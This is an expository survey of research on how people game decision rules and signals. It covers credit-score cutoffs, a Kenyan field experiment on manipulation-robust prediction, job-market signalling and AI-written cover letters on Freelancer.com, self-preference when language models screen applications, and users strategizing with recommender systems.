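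Hu and colleagues show that helping group B with its costs can backfire. Suppose B is so large that the lender has set its cutoff at 650, and the lender then offers to pay half of B's costs. Both groups can now afford 100 points, so the lender raises the cutoff to 700 and makes no mistakes. But a member of B with an honest score of 620 used to spend 0.60 and now spends 0.80, even with the subsidy, and one at 650 used to spend nothing and now spends 0.50. Nobody in B gains, and many members of A pay more or lose their loans. The lender gains if its mistakes were costing it more than the subsidy does. This doesn't happen in every case, but making it cheaper to raise scores doesn't guarantee a fairer result.

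### When the higher score is deserved

So far, every increase in score has come from gaming, which changes what the model observes but not the quality it is meant to measure. Nobody in Hardt and colleagues' game can improve, which would mean changing the quality itself, because the Jury has to judge people by their original features. In practice, the lender often can't tell whether a higher score comes from gaming or improvement.

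Exam preparation is hard to classify as either gaming or improvement. Hu and colleagues treat test-preparation courses for the American SAT as manipulation because they train students in the exam's format, but concede that the courses also teach some of the content. A student who spends forty hours on a course may learn a little algebra and a lot about answering multiple-choice questions, and no one can tell from the score how much of each the student learned.

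Paying down debt before applying for a loan is just as awkward. Suppose three applicants each cut a card balance by £1,000 and gain 20 points. The first spends less for six months, so she pays less interest and probably has better habits. The second borrows the £1,000 from a cousin and must repay it after the loan comes through. The third uses up his savings, so he pays less interest but has nothing left if his car breaks down. The lender sees the same change in all three. If it raises its cutoff to cancel out those 20 points, it penalises the first applicant for doing what it would want every borrower to do.

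In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan asked when a rule can get people to make the right kind of effort. In their model, people divide a fixed amount of effort among several activities, and the evaluator sees only the resulting features. One of their examples is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 10 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 10 points to the homework, and an hour of study adds 6 points to each. If the grade depends only on the test, an hour of cheating raises it by 10 points and an hour of study by only 6, so the student has more to gain from cheating. If the test and the homework each count for half, an hour of study adds 6 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 5, so the student studies.

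If an hour of study added only 4 points to each score, no choice of weights would make studying worthwhile, because the student could get the same points with 48 minutes of cheating and copying. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, in general, a rule can induce a kind of effort only if people can't produce the same features with less total effort. They also prove that if any reasonable rule can induce that effort, a simple weighted sum can. A lender that looks only at card balances might therefore add a feature that also improves when someone saves, such as six months of bank statements, and keep the formula simple.

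Checking features one after another can make a decision rule easier to game. Lee Cohen and colleagues showed in *Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023) that people can sometimes pass a series of tests that they couldn't pass all at once. For example, a lender might check card debt in the first week and savings in the second. An applicant with £1,000 in the bank uses it to pay off the card and pass the debt check, then borrows the £1,000 back on the card to pass the savings check.

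All of this assumes that the lender knows which changes would make people more likely to repay, but its records don't contain that information. Suppose people who have spent ten years in the same job repay more often. A steady job may make repayment easier, or conscientious people may both keep their jobs and repay their loans. The past data could be identical either way. If the lender rewards long tenure and some applicants stay in jobs they would have left, repayment improves only if the steady job itself makes repayment easier. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt proved in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as causal inference, because any procedure that reliably produced such rules could also be used to work out what causes what.

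A lender could avoid some of the trouble by using only features known to cause repayment. But it would lose accuracy, because features that don't cause an outcome, like the books in the admissions example, can still predict it well.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Most of this theory assumes that the difficulty of gaming a rule is known. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this difficulty, built decision rules from the measurements and tested the rules on people who had a reason to game them. They believe theirs is the first study to do all of this in a field experiment. They ran the experiment in Nairobi, where many lenders score borrowers by how they use their phones. Around that time, about 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding.

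The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners, who installed an app that recorded more than a thousand features of their phone use, such as how often they called and texted. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people weekly rewards about the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya.

The first stage measured the cost of changing behaviour. Each week the app gave each participant a random challenge, such as earning 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. (A shilling was worth about one US cent.) In some weeks it asked for no change, which showed how people normally used their phones. The researchers assumed that doing an action d times more or fewer than usual costs a person ½cd². If each action earns β, the best response is to change by β/c, where one more action costs as much as it earns.

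The estimated c, in cents, was about 0.035 for a text sent and 0.48 for a call made, so a payment of one cent per action should produce about 29 extra texts but only two extra calls. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, and the average length of a call hardly changed. People who said they had advanced technical skills found gaming about 9 per cent easier. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

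These differences between people cause most of the damage. If everyone had the same costs, a reward would move everyone by the same amount, and the decision-maker could simply subtract it, as the lender did by raising its cutoff from 600 to 700. When costs differ, a high count may mean that the person is the type the rule is looking for or that he is good at gaming. (If the people who find gaming easy are also the ones the decision-maker wants, gaming can even make the prediction better, much as in Michael Spence's theory of signalling.)

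A standard regression picks a formula α + βx that best fits people's normal behaviour x. The robust rule picks the formula that will fit after they respond. With one feature, it minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

where y is the payment the person ought to get. In practice this reduces the weight on features that are easy to game, or moves the weight to others.

In one of the researchers' simulations, a random half of the people find gaming ten times as easy as the rest. The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Repeated retraining alternated between two bad rules and had not settled after a thousand rounds. The robust rule fitted the training data much worse, with an error of 7.27, but its error in use was 6.86. The researchers chose the simulation's numbers to make gaming matter a great deal.

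In the second stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted from their phone use that they had a certain trait, such as high income or intelligence. It assigned the standard or the robust rule at random. It showed some people only the trait being predicted, and gave others the exact formula with a calculator for working out their payment. The standard rule for income rewarded outgoing calls and incoming texts and penalised outgoing texts. The robust rule cut the penalty on outgoing texts by about three quarters, ignored incoming texts and added a small penalty for texts in the evening.

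The researchers measured error as the typical gap between what a person received and what he should have received. Across all the characteristics they tried, the results were:

| | Formula kept secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23 per cent. If the decision-maker switched to the robust rule when disclosing the formula, error would be only 9.3 per cent higher than under the secret standard rule. The robust rule itself did about 11 per cent worse when disclosed than when kept secret. An earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), put the losses at 17 and 6 per cent.

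The robust rule's advantage under disclosure is statistically significant for all characteristics together but not for income alone. The loss of accuracy from disclosure is less certain than it appears from the headline figures. Some people had already been paid in the first stage to change behaviours that a rule later used, and the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* repeats the comparison without them. Under disclosure, the robust rule still has a smaller error than the standard rule, $4.11 against $4.68. But the standard rule now has a larger error when secret, $5.12, than when disclosed, so the comparison shows no loss of accuracy from disclosure in this group. The secret-rule figure is noisy, and this may be chance.

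Another limit is that phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence, so paying everyone the average amount would have been almost as accurate as the standard rule before anyone gamed it. Björkegren and colleagues attribute this to the small, fairly uniform sample and the short observation period. They also chose characteristics for which the two rules differed enough to compare, and they acknowledge that these may be more sensitive to gaming than randomly selected ones. A real lender would have data that predicted outcomes better, and its applicants would probably try harder to game the rule.

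### People who miss the best response

The Kenyan participants didn't respond as the theory assumes. When the formula was secret, 61 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that the formula penalised. People who wanted to look like high earners appear to have sent more texts and made fewer calls, the opposite of what the formula rewarded, although the changes for this challenge were too noisy to be sure. When people could see the formula, 75 per cent of the changes went in the direction it rewarded, but only 17 per cent did so by a statistically significant amount. The researchers' model predicted far more gaming than occurred. It put the error of the disclosed standard rule at $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64.

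Raman Ebrahimi, Kristen Vaccaro and Parinaz Naghizadeh studied one reason for such mistakes in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024). They model people who misjudge how much weight a rule gives to each feature and so put too much effort into some and too little into others, and they found biases of this kind in user studies. They also find that biased responses can leave a firm better or worse off than perfectly rational ones. Suppose a loan applicant needs 30 points and has £10 to spend. Each pound buys three points if spent on one feature and one point if spent on another. He can get exactly 30 points by spending everything on the first feature, but if he splits the money evenly, he gets 20 points and no loan. His mistake saves the lender money if he would have defaulted, but the lender loses a good customer if he would have repaid.

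Such mistakes matter a great deal to a lender that has raised its cutoff to 700, because the higher cutoff works only if qualified applicants get the points they need. If half of the qualified applicants who score between 600 and 699 don't know about the trick or don't want to use it, the lender rejects that half. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to play exact best responses in practice.

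Meena Jagadeesan, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt made a broader objection in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021). If everyone best-responded perfectly, all applicants with honest scores between 600 and 699 would show up at exactly 700, leaving a gap just below it in the lender's data. Real populations often show no such pattern. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt also prove that if even a small fraction of people don't respond, the desirable stable rules disappear. In the lending example, a few honest applicants would remain at 650. A lender that learned they were good borrowers would want to lower its cutoff, and the others would start faking their way past the new one.

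These results cast more doubt on the exact numbers than on the basic idea. Kenyans who could see the formula mostly changed their behavior in the direction it rewarded, and a rule that allowed for this did better than one that didn't. The robust rule did better because it avoided features that were very easy to game. To identify those features, a decision-maker needs only a rough idea of how hard each one is to manipulate, not an accurate forecast of the gaming.

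### Secrecy, disclosure and audits

Many decision-makers deal with gaming by keeping their rules secret, and some evidence suggests that disclosing them can encourage manipulation. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that determined who was eligible for social programmes. The manipulation that followed corresponded to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. Anecdotes also described families hiding their assets or borrowing other people's children.

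But a secret rule can leak, and Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a single day and vanished. A lender that relies on secrecy may get no warning before a loss like this. Secrecy also favours people who can afford 30 SIM cards or who know someone at the lender, so it may widen the difference in costs that Hu and colleagues worry about.

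Keeping a rule secret can hurt the lender even if no applicant works it out. Suppose the lender sets a secret cutoff of 700 to allow for gaming, and applicants guess that it is 660. A qualified applicant at 620 raises her score to 660 and is refused. Another at 670 thinks she is already above the cutoff, leaves her score alone and is also refused. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues call the extra error from hiding such a robust rule the "price of opacity", and they give conditions under which it is positive and the lender does better to publish. In the Kenyan results, however, both kinds of rule had smaller errors when secret, though the difference may not be reliable.

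The case for disclosure is stronger when people can improve. An applicant who doesn't know that her card balance counts against her has one less reason to pay it off, and people in Kenya who had to guess what counted mostly guessed wrong. The European Union's data protection law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, so they may not be able to keep a rule fully secret. Where the features are easy to fake and improvement is unlikely, as with spam, disclosure makes gaming easier and has little benefit.

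A lender can also make faking riskier. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as a factor missing from the standard theory. Suppose the lender checks 5 per cent of applications and can impose a penalty of 20 times the value of the loan on anyone whose application is falsified. The expected penalty is then 0.05 × 20 = 1 times the value of the loan, so an applicant gains nothing by faking even one point. The lender can put its cutoff back to 600, publish it, and spare honest applicants the cost of buying points. Such an audit would catch an invented salary, but not an applicant who moved a card balance to another bank for a week, because nothing in that application is false.

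## Signals that lose their meaning when they become cheap

A lender can learn something from a credit score even if the applicant has never tried to influence it, and gaming makes the score less informative. Some other signals are informative only because they take effort to send. Writing a careful letter about a small job doesn't make a freelance programmer any better at programming. But if careful letters are less of a burden for good programmers than for bad ones, an employer can learn something from who writes one.

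*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when an employer can learn about applicants from the choices they make. The employer can't tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them, but can see some things they can't change, such as age, and others they can, such as education. Spence called the changeable ones signals. A signal separates more productive applicants from less productive ones only if it costs the more productive ones less. If it costs everyone the same, applicants facing the same wages all make the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from it.

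### The numbers behind a separating signal

Suppose an applicant gains 1 if the employer judges her to be a good worker, and each unit of effort reduces her payoff by 0.5 if she is good and by 1 if she is bad. The employer judges anyone who puts in at least e units to be good. Bad workers won't make the effort if e is more than 1, because they would lose more than they gain. Good workers will if e is less than 2, because 0.5e is then less than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. At 1.5, for example, a good worker loses 0.75 to gain 1, while a bad worker would lose 1.5.

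This is an equilibrium because the employer's belief comes true. Spence described a feedback loop in which beliefs determine wages, wages determine who makes the effort, and the performance of the people hired confirms or corrects the beliefs. As with performatively stable models, there can be more than one equilibrium. A requirement of 1.2 is as self-confirming as one of 1.9, but good workers can meet it with much less effort.

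Now suppose a writing tool cuts the cost of a unit of effort to 0.1 for everybody. Both groups will then put in up to 10 units. Everyone will meet a requirement of 10 or less and nobody will meet a higher one, so the employer can't set a requirement that separates the groups.

Making letters easier to write would not have this effect if bad workers still needed more effort than good ones. If the tool had cut the effort to 0.1 for good workers and 0.2 for bad ones, any requirement between 5 and 10 would separate them, and good workers would put in as much total effort as before. In practice, the employer may not be able to raise the requirement that much, since a letter that already covers every detail of a job can't be made five times as relevant.

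Losing a signal can leave people better off. In Spence's example, the costs are the same as above, bad workers produce 1 and good workers produce 2, and employers pay people what they expect them to produce. Suppose a quarter of workers are bad. Without a signal, everyone earns the average, 1.75. With a requirement of 1.2, bad workers earn 1, and good workers earn 2 but spend 0.6 to meet it, which leaves them 1.4. Both groups are worse off, and meeting the requirement hasn't increased output. In *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, a lecture note on Spence's paper, Autor concludes that a free market can supply too much information, because the information may be worth less to society than it costs to convey.

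### Learning who is good at signalling

In Spence's example, the people who find the signal easy are exactly the people the employer wants, but real applicants can find it easy for other reasons. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) distinguishes a person's natural action (what she would do if nobody were judging her) from her gaming ability (how easily she can do more). An observer who sees a high level of the action can't tell which of the two produced it, and the same problem arose with the Kenyan phone users. As the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, the observed action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

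Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show what a decision-maker should do about it. The observed action is

x = η + mβγ

where η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, m is how easy the action is to manipulate, and β is the weight that the decision-maker gives to x. The decision-maker wants its decision to match η. If η and γ are unrelated and both have a variance of 1, and m is 1, the average squared error is

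(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming ability.

| Weight on the action | Average squared error | Weight that a regression on the resulting data would recommend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A decision-maker that overlooks gaming uses a weight of 1 and does no better than if it had ignored the data. If it retrains repeatedly, the weight settles at 0.68. The best weight is 0.59, but to keep it there, the decision-maker must accept a weight that fits its own data less well than 0.74 would. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always lower than a positive stable weight. They also point out that a bank with many competitors may be unable to keep to the best weight, because using credit information less than its rivals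 do would put it at a disadvantage. The same applies to employers in a crowded labour market.

Frankel and Kartik (2020) note in slides on the same work that the advice reverses if the decision-maker wants to find people with high gaming ability. A stronger incentive then makes the action more informative. A cover letter's value to an employer therefore depends on whether people who find cover letters easy to write are also good at the job.

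### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal, which serves as a cover letter. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used the platform's records to test whether these letters had worked as signals. They studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250.

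The researchers measured how well a letter was tailored to a job by giving both texts to a language model and having it score the letter from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the applicant had read the post, understood the goal of the task and avoided boilerplate. The other four were relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The job-specific criteria counted double, but the researchers set them to zero if the worker had sent an almost identical letter to another employer. The total ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

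Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, letters scored 5.2 on average. Scoring one standard deviation higher, about 3 points, improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, when the average bid was $149. Employers were willing to pay more for workers whose letters scored higher on the job-specific part, but showed no clear willingness to pay for a higher score on the general part.

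Workers took only about a minute and a half, on average, from opening a job post to applying. Still, the same worker wrote a better-tailored letter when she spent longer on it, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The letters therefore gave employers some evidence of effort, which predicted good work.

By the spring of 2024, the average score had risen to 7.5, and one standard deviation was worth only $14.85. Scores had also become more spread out, so the effect of a single point on an employer's choice fell even further, by almost two thirds. A hired worker's score no longer predicted a five-star rating, although the time she had spent still did. Employers could no longer learn much about workers from the differences between their letters. Letters from the platform's own AI writing tool averaged 11.9, and among these, workers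 who spent longer had lower scores.

### A simulated market without signals

These comparisons don't show who would get the jobs if letters became worthless. Galdin and Silbert estimated this with a model of the market before ChatGPT, in which more able workers find it easier to put effort into an application. They inferred each worker's ability from the price she asked and the time she spent on her application. In the model, an employer would pay an extra $52 for a worker whose ability was one standard deviation higher. The correlation between letters and ability was 0.55, whereas the other things an employer could see, such as reputation and country, explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability.

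The researchers then removed the letters and left everything else as it was. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. This was partly because employers could no longer tell the two groups apart, and partly because workers had to compete more on price and more able workers tended to have higher costs. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost lost the most, with 24 per cent fewer hires.

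Average wages fell by 5 per cent. Employers gained slightly, because the lower pay more than made up for the weaker workers. The combined gain to workers and employers fell by 1 per cent, even though nobody had to spend time on letters any more. By this estimate, the benefit of the signals on Freelancer.com slightly outweighed the time spent writing them, unlike in Spence's example.

The figures of 19 and 14 per cent depend on how the model defines ability. It treats workers who put effort into applications as able, so a good programmer who hates writing applications counts as a weak one. The five-star ratings suggest that effort and ability are correlated on average, but they cover only workers who were hired.

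### The arrival of a writing tool

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform, Freelancer.com, before and after it introduced an AI writing tool. On 19 April 2023, without advance notice, the site added a button that wrote a cover letter from the job post and the worker's profile. Only workers on the higher-priced membership plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The data cover 5.8 million applications to 114,244 web-programming and internet-marketing jobs between January and September 2023.

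Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how many words a letter shared with the job post, giving more weight to words that were rare elsewhere. They compared changes in tailoring between workers with and without access to the tool. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. The workers who had previously written the most generic letters improved the most. Access also appeared to raise by 5 per cent the chance of a callback, meaning that the employer starts a private conversation with the applicant. The callback result is weak because it disappears if the two groups could already have been following slightly different trends.

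Across the market, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 per cent after the launch, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened by 70 per cent for letters from the tool and by 36 per cent for all other letters. Some of those other applicants may have used ChatGPT, but those who wrote their own letters also benefited less from tailoring, because employers couldn't reliably tell which letters applicants had written themselves. Employers who had hired on the platform in the previous three months discounted tailoring by 51 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for those who hadn't.

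Employers turned to work histories instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the platform calculates from past jobs and reviews, became 22 per cent stronger.

These market-wide figures compare the market before and after the launch, without a comparison group, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only five weeks earlier. In a monthly analysis that accounts for GPT-4's release, tailoring still lost value in the first month after the launch and did not recover.

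Even so, the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project did not change noticeably, nor did the prices workers asked for or received.

### Why the totals stayed the same

Galdin and Silbert's simulation removes signalling completely, so these stable totals don't necessarily contradict it. After the tool launched in 2023, workers used it for only 17 per cent of applications, and the link between tailoring and callbacks was about half as strong as before. If losing half of the signal had half of the simulated effect, hiring would fall by less than 1 per cent and wages by 2 or 3 per cent. Changes that small would be hard to detect in a few months of data.

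The totals also don't show who gets the jobs. Even when signalling disappears entirely in the simulation, employers who don't abandon their posts fill only 1.5 per cent fewer of them, but they hire noticeably weaker workers. Cui and colleagues didn't measure ability, so a smaller decline in the quality of hires could have gone undetected in 2023. The steady completion rate is some evidence against a large decline, but a worker can complete a job without doing it well.

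Cui and colleagues suggest that work histories partly made up for the letters' lost value as a signal. That may be why employers kept hiring at the same rate, but a steady rate doesn't show that they chose equally good workers. Employers in the simulation can also see reputations, and they still hire more of the weakest applicants.

Galdin and Silbert's raw data cover a longer period and do show a fall in prices. The average winning bid fell by almost 5 per cent, from $113 before ChatGPT to $108 afterwards, which is close to what the simulation predicts for a complete loss of signalling. But the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63 over the same period, and the extra competition could have lowered prices by itself. Neither study directly observed a shift towards weaker workers.

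### What employers can use instead

A good reputation is harder to produce than a good letter, because workers earn it by completing jobs. This favours established workers over newcomers, who need a reputation to get the jobs that would build one. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers would pay about $87 more for a worker with a high reputation than for an otherwise similar newcomer, on jobs that typically paid a little over $100. More than a quarter of workers behaved as if they would pay to be hired, which the researchers attribute mainly to the value of building a reputation. If letters no longer help, able newcomers will have to rely even more on very low bids. Cui and colleagues warn that losing letters as a signal could be worse in markets such as college admissions or first jobs, where applicants may have no record to show.

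An employer who gets 63 applications for a small job may also let a language model do the first reading. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that these models favour their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés from before language models were widely used, removed the opening summary from each, and had several models write a new one from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the stronger. After the researchers adjusted for measurable features of the writing, the main models were still 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to pick their own summary than the human one. A gap of 80 points means a model picks its own summary nine times out of ten.

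The models were less consistent when they compared their own summaries with those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own much more often than Llama 3.3's, but GPT-4o did not consistently choose its own over other models'. An employer that screens with GPT-4o may therefore favour machine-written text in general.

In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had their summaries written by the same model the employer used were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. It might be smaller in practice, because the models saw only the two summaries, without a job description or the rest of the résumé. The models tested are also now old, and no real employers took part. Simple changes, such as telling the model to ignore who wrote the text or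 combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced its bias towards its own writing by 17 to 63 per cent.

When a screening model has this bias, a good result partly reflects which software the applicant used, which is a kind of gaming ability in Frankel and Kartik's sense. An applicant's best response is to find out which model the employer uses and write with it, which is easier if many employers use the same one. If every applicant does this, the advantage disappears, but the employer learns no more from the letters than before.

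Employers could instead demand something that an AI tool can't do for the applicant. Galdin and Silbert suggest better screening technology, or contracts that encourage short trial hires so that employers can learn about workers on the job. Another possibility is a live coding test, which would separate good programmers from bad ones if the employer could be sure that the applicant had no AI help. But a live test takes the employer's time too. A fifteen-minute call with each of 63 applicants would take nearly 16 hours, for a job worth about $108. The employer would have time to test only a few of them, and would have to choose those few by price, reputation or letter.

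### Able people who write badly

Making application letters easier to write could also make hiring fairer, because some people can do a job well but can't write a good letter about it. Many of the workers on Freelancer.com live in India and Pakistan and may be writing in a second or third language. In research cited by Cui and colleagues, Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton found that a tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar improved job seekers' chances of being hired without making employers less satisfied with them.

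Frankel and Kartik's model helps explain this result. When the job is programming, skill in written English is mostly a form of gaming ability, and it misleads employers because applicants differ in it. A tool that raised everyone's English to the same standard would make the remaining differences between letters more informative. But if the tool also writes the letter from the job post, the letter is no longer evidence that the applicant has read the post and thought about it, which is what employers used to pay for.

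The evidence doesn't show how many able people with poor writing skills gained from AI-written letters. The weakest writers on Freelancer.com improved their letters most, but Cui and colleagues don't know how good those writers were at the work. Galdin and Silbert's simulation can't show this either, because it would count many able people who write poorly as low in ability.

Effort may still matter after the tool has written the first draft. Workers sent more than three quarters of the tool's letters within a minute of clicking the button. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a draft, her chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, while the average for letters from the tool was only 0.44 per cent. Cui and colleagues caution that the extra time may not have caused the difference, since workers may take more trouble over the jobs that suit them best.

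Galdin and Silbert expect language models to do more good where workers can find jobs easily. A worker there can use one to describe the work she wants, and both she and the employer benefit if the description is accurate. But when dozens of people apply for the same small job, each has a reason to send the most impressive letter the tool can write.

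## Trust between people and the systems that learn from them

Many people use the same music service or ride-hailing app every day for years, whereas a freelancer may write to a particular employer only once. The platform learns from what its users do, and they learn how it reacts. What they choose to reveal depends partly on whether they trust the platform.

To trust someone is to make yourself vulnerable to them because you expect them to treat you well. Relying on someone doesn't require that expectation. A driver may depend on the only ride-hailing app in her town and still expect it to cut her pay whenever it can. A platform is trustworthy if it would treat her well even when it could gain by doing otherwise. She can trust a platform that isn't trustworthy, or distrust one that is. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, add that the two sides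 don't need to want exactly the same things, and that a platform may deserve one user's trust and not another's.

### The trust game

Suppose a user can give a platform something worth 10 to her, such as a detailed record of what she reads. The platform can turn it into something worth 30, then either return 15 to her as better service or keep everything. If they deal only once, the platform does better by keeping everything. The user can work this out, so she keeps her 10 and the platform gets nothing, although both would have been better off with 15 each.

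Real people are more trusting than this. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe ran a version of the game with money in 1995. They gave 32 people $10 each and let them send any part of it to a stranger, who received three times the amount and could return any share of it. Thirty of them sent something. On average they sent $5.16 and got back $4.66, so they lost a little money.

Now suppose the user comes back every month, but leaves for good if the platform ever keeps everything. Let δ be the platform's discount factor, the value it puts today on a gain of 1 next month. If it always returns her share, it earns

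15 + 15δ + 15δ² + … = 15/(1 − δ)

A platform that earns 15 each month by honouring a user's trust could instead betray her, earning 30 once and nothing afterwards. Honouring her trust is at least as profitable when 15/(1 − δ) is at least 30, so the discount factor δ must be at least ½. This factor depends both on how much the platform values future gains and on how likely the user is to stay. If the platform values next month's gain at 0.9 of today's but thinks she has only a 50 per cent chance of still being around, its effective discount factor is 0.45, and it will betray her.

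This also assumes that she notices when the platform betrays her trust. She can tell when her recommendations get worse, but probably not when the platform sells her reading record. If she notices each betrayal with probability q, honouring her trust is in the platform's interest only when its discount factor δ is at least 1/(1 + q). That minimum is 0.8 if she notices one betrayal in four, and about 0.91 if she notices one in ten. If she has no other service to go to, she can't credibly threaten to leave, however many betrayals she notices.

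### When acting naturally is the best long-run plan

A recommendation platform relies on its users to behave honestly. In *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation* (2022), Cen, Ilyas and Madry say that a user trusts the platform if acting on her present preferences at every step is also her best long-run strategy, so that she gains nothing by hiding some of what she likes.

This definition is demanding and leaves out what the user feels. A user who does not know that the service is learning from him will click on whatever he likes. In the data, his behavior looks the same as trust, but he has not judged that the platform will treat him well.

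The 2023 paper analyses what happens when users do hold back. Strategization is the paper's term for this, and it means that users change their present behaviour to influence what the platform will later do for them. In the main example, a platform sorts films into horror and comedy. One user likes four in five horror films and one in five comedies. He gains 1 each time he clicks on a film he likes, and the platform gains 1 from every click.

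The platform sorts users into only three types: those who click only on horror, those who click only on comedy, and those who click on anything. This user likes 80 per cent of the horror films he is shown and 20 per cent of the comedies. If he clicks on every film he likes, the platform puts him in the third group and makes half of his recommendations comedies, so he likes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 of what he sees. If he ignores all comedies, even the ones he would enjoy, the platform classifies him as a horror fan and shows him horror 99 per cent of the time. He then likes about 0.8 of what he sees, and the platform also benefits, getting about 0.8 clicks per recommendation instead of 0.5.

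A platform can mispredict how users will respond to a change in its algorithm. Suppose it considers demoting violent films, which include most of the horror films a user likes. Its records show that he never clicks on comedies, so it predicts that he will click far less after the change. But he ignored comedies only because of how the old algorithm would have reacted, and he might start clicking on them under the new one. Cen and colleagues prove that in some cases the platform predicts a loss of clicks from a change that would increase them.

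A more detailed model of users can also leave both the platform and the user worse off. Suppose the platform adds a fourth type that fits the user's disguised behaviour more closely than the type "clicks only on horror", but comes with recommendations he likes less. His old trick stops working, and he has to distort his behaviour further to get a decent feed.

None of this happens with users who simply click on what they like, because a platform with a fine enough set of user models can predict the effect of a new algorithm on them as accurately as it wants. For strategic users, Cen and colleagues prove that there is always some new algorithm, close to the current one, for which the prediction fails badly under some set of user preferences. A real platform may never try that algorithm or have those users, so the proof doesn't show how often predictions fail in practice. The theory also assumes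 that users know exactly how the algorithm works and that their tastes stay the same, although recommendations may change tastes too.

### Likes, dislikes and a music player

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave this way. They built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs, and recruited 750 people to use it for two five-minute sessions. They analysed the results of 657 participants, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually.

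The researchers told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and gave the rest no information. The player actually chose the songs at random for everyone, so any difference between the groups came from what people believed.

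Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. (The abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages make it about 1.8.) Those who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, so they seem to have spent the session teaching the player instead of enjoying the music.

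The instructions' mention of the like button can't be the only reason people pressed it. The instructions about listening time didn't mention likes, yet people who read them gave three fewer likes and dislikes than people who got no information. The promise of recommendations also changed behaviour that no instruction had mentioned, such as pausing and moving around within a song.

The researchers found no clear sign that information about the algorithm had more effect on people who expected recommendations. This result fits the theory less well, because if people respond to the information in order to get better recommendations, those who expect recommendations should respond more. People who expected recommendations gave more likes regardless of what they had heard about the algorithm, perhaps because they assumed from experience that likes count most, or perhaps because they were paying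 more attention.

After the experiment, about 47 per cent of participants described strategizing on services they used in everyday life. Some kept several YouTube accounts or used a private browser window, and one gave a thumbs-up to a song he hated because he wanted more punk. The 47 per cent figure is rough. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, and the question suggested examples of strategizing. The study also doesn't show whether these tricks work. Its participants had been told something about the algorithm, whereas users of a real service have to guess.

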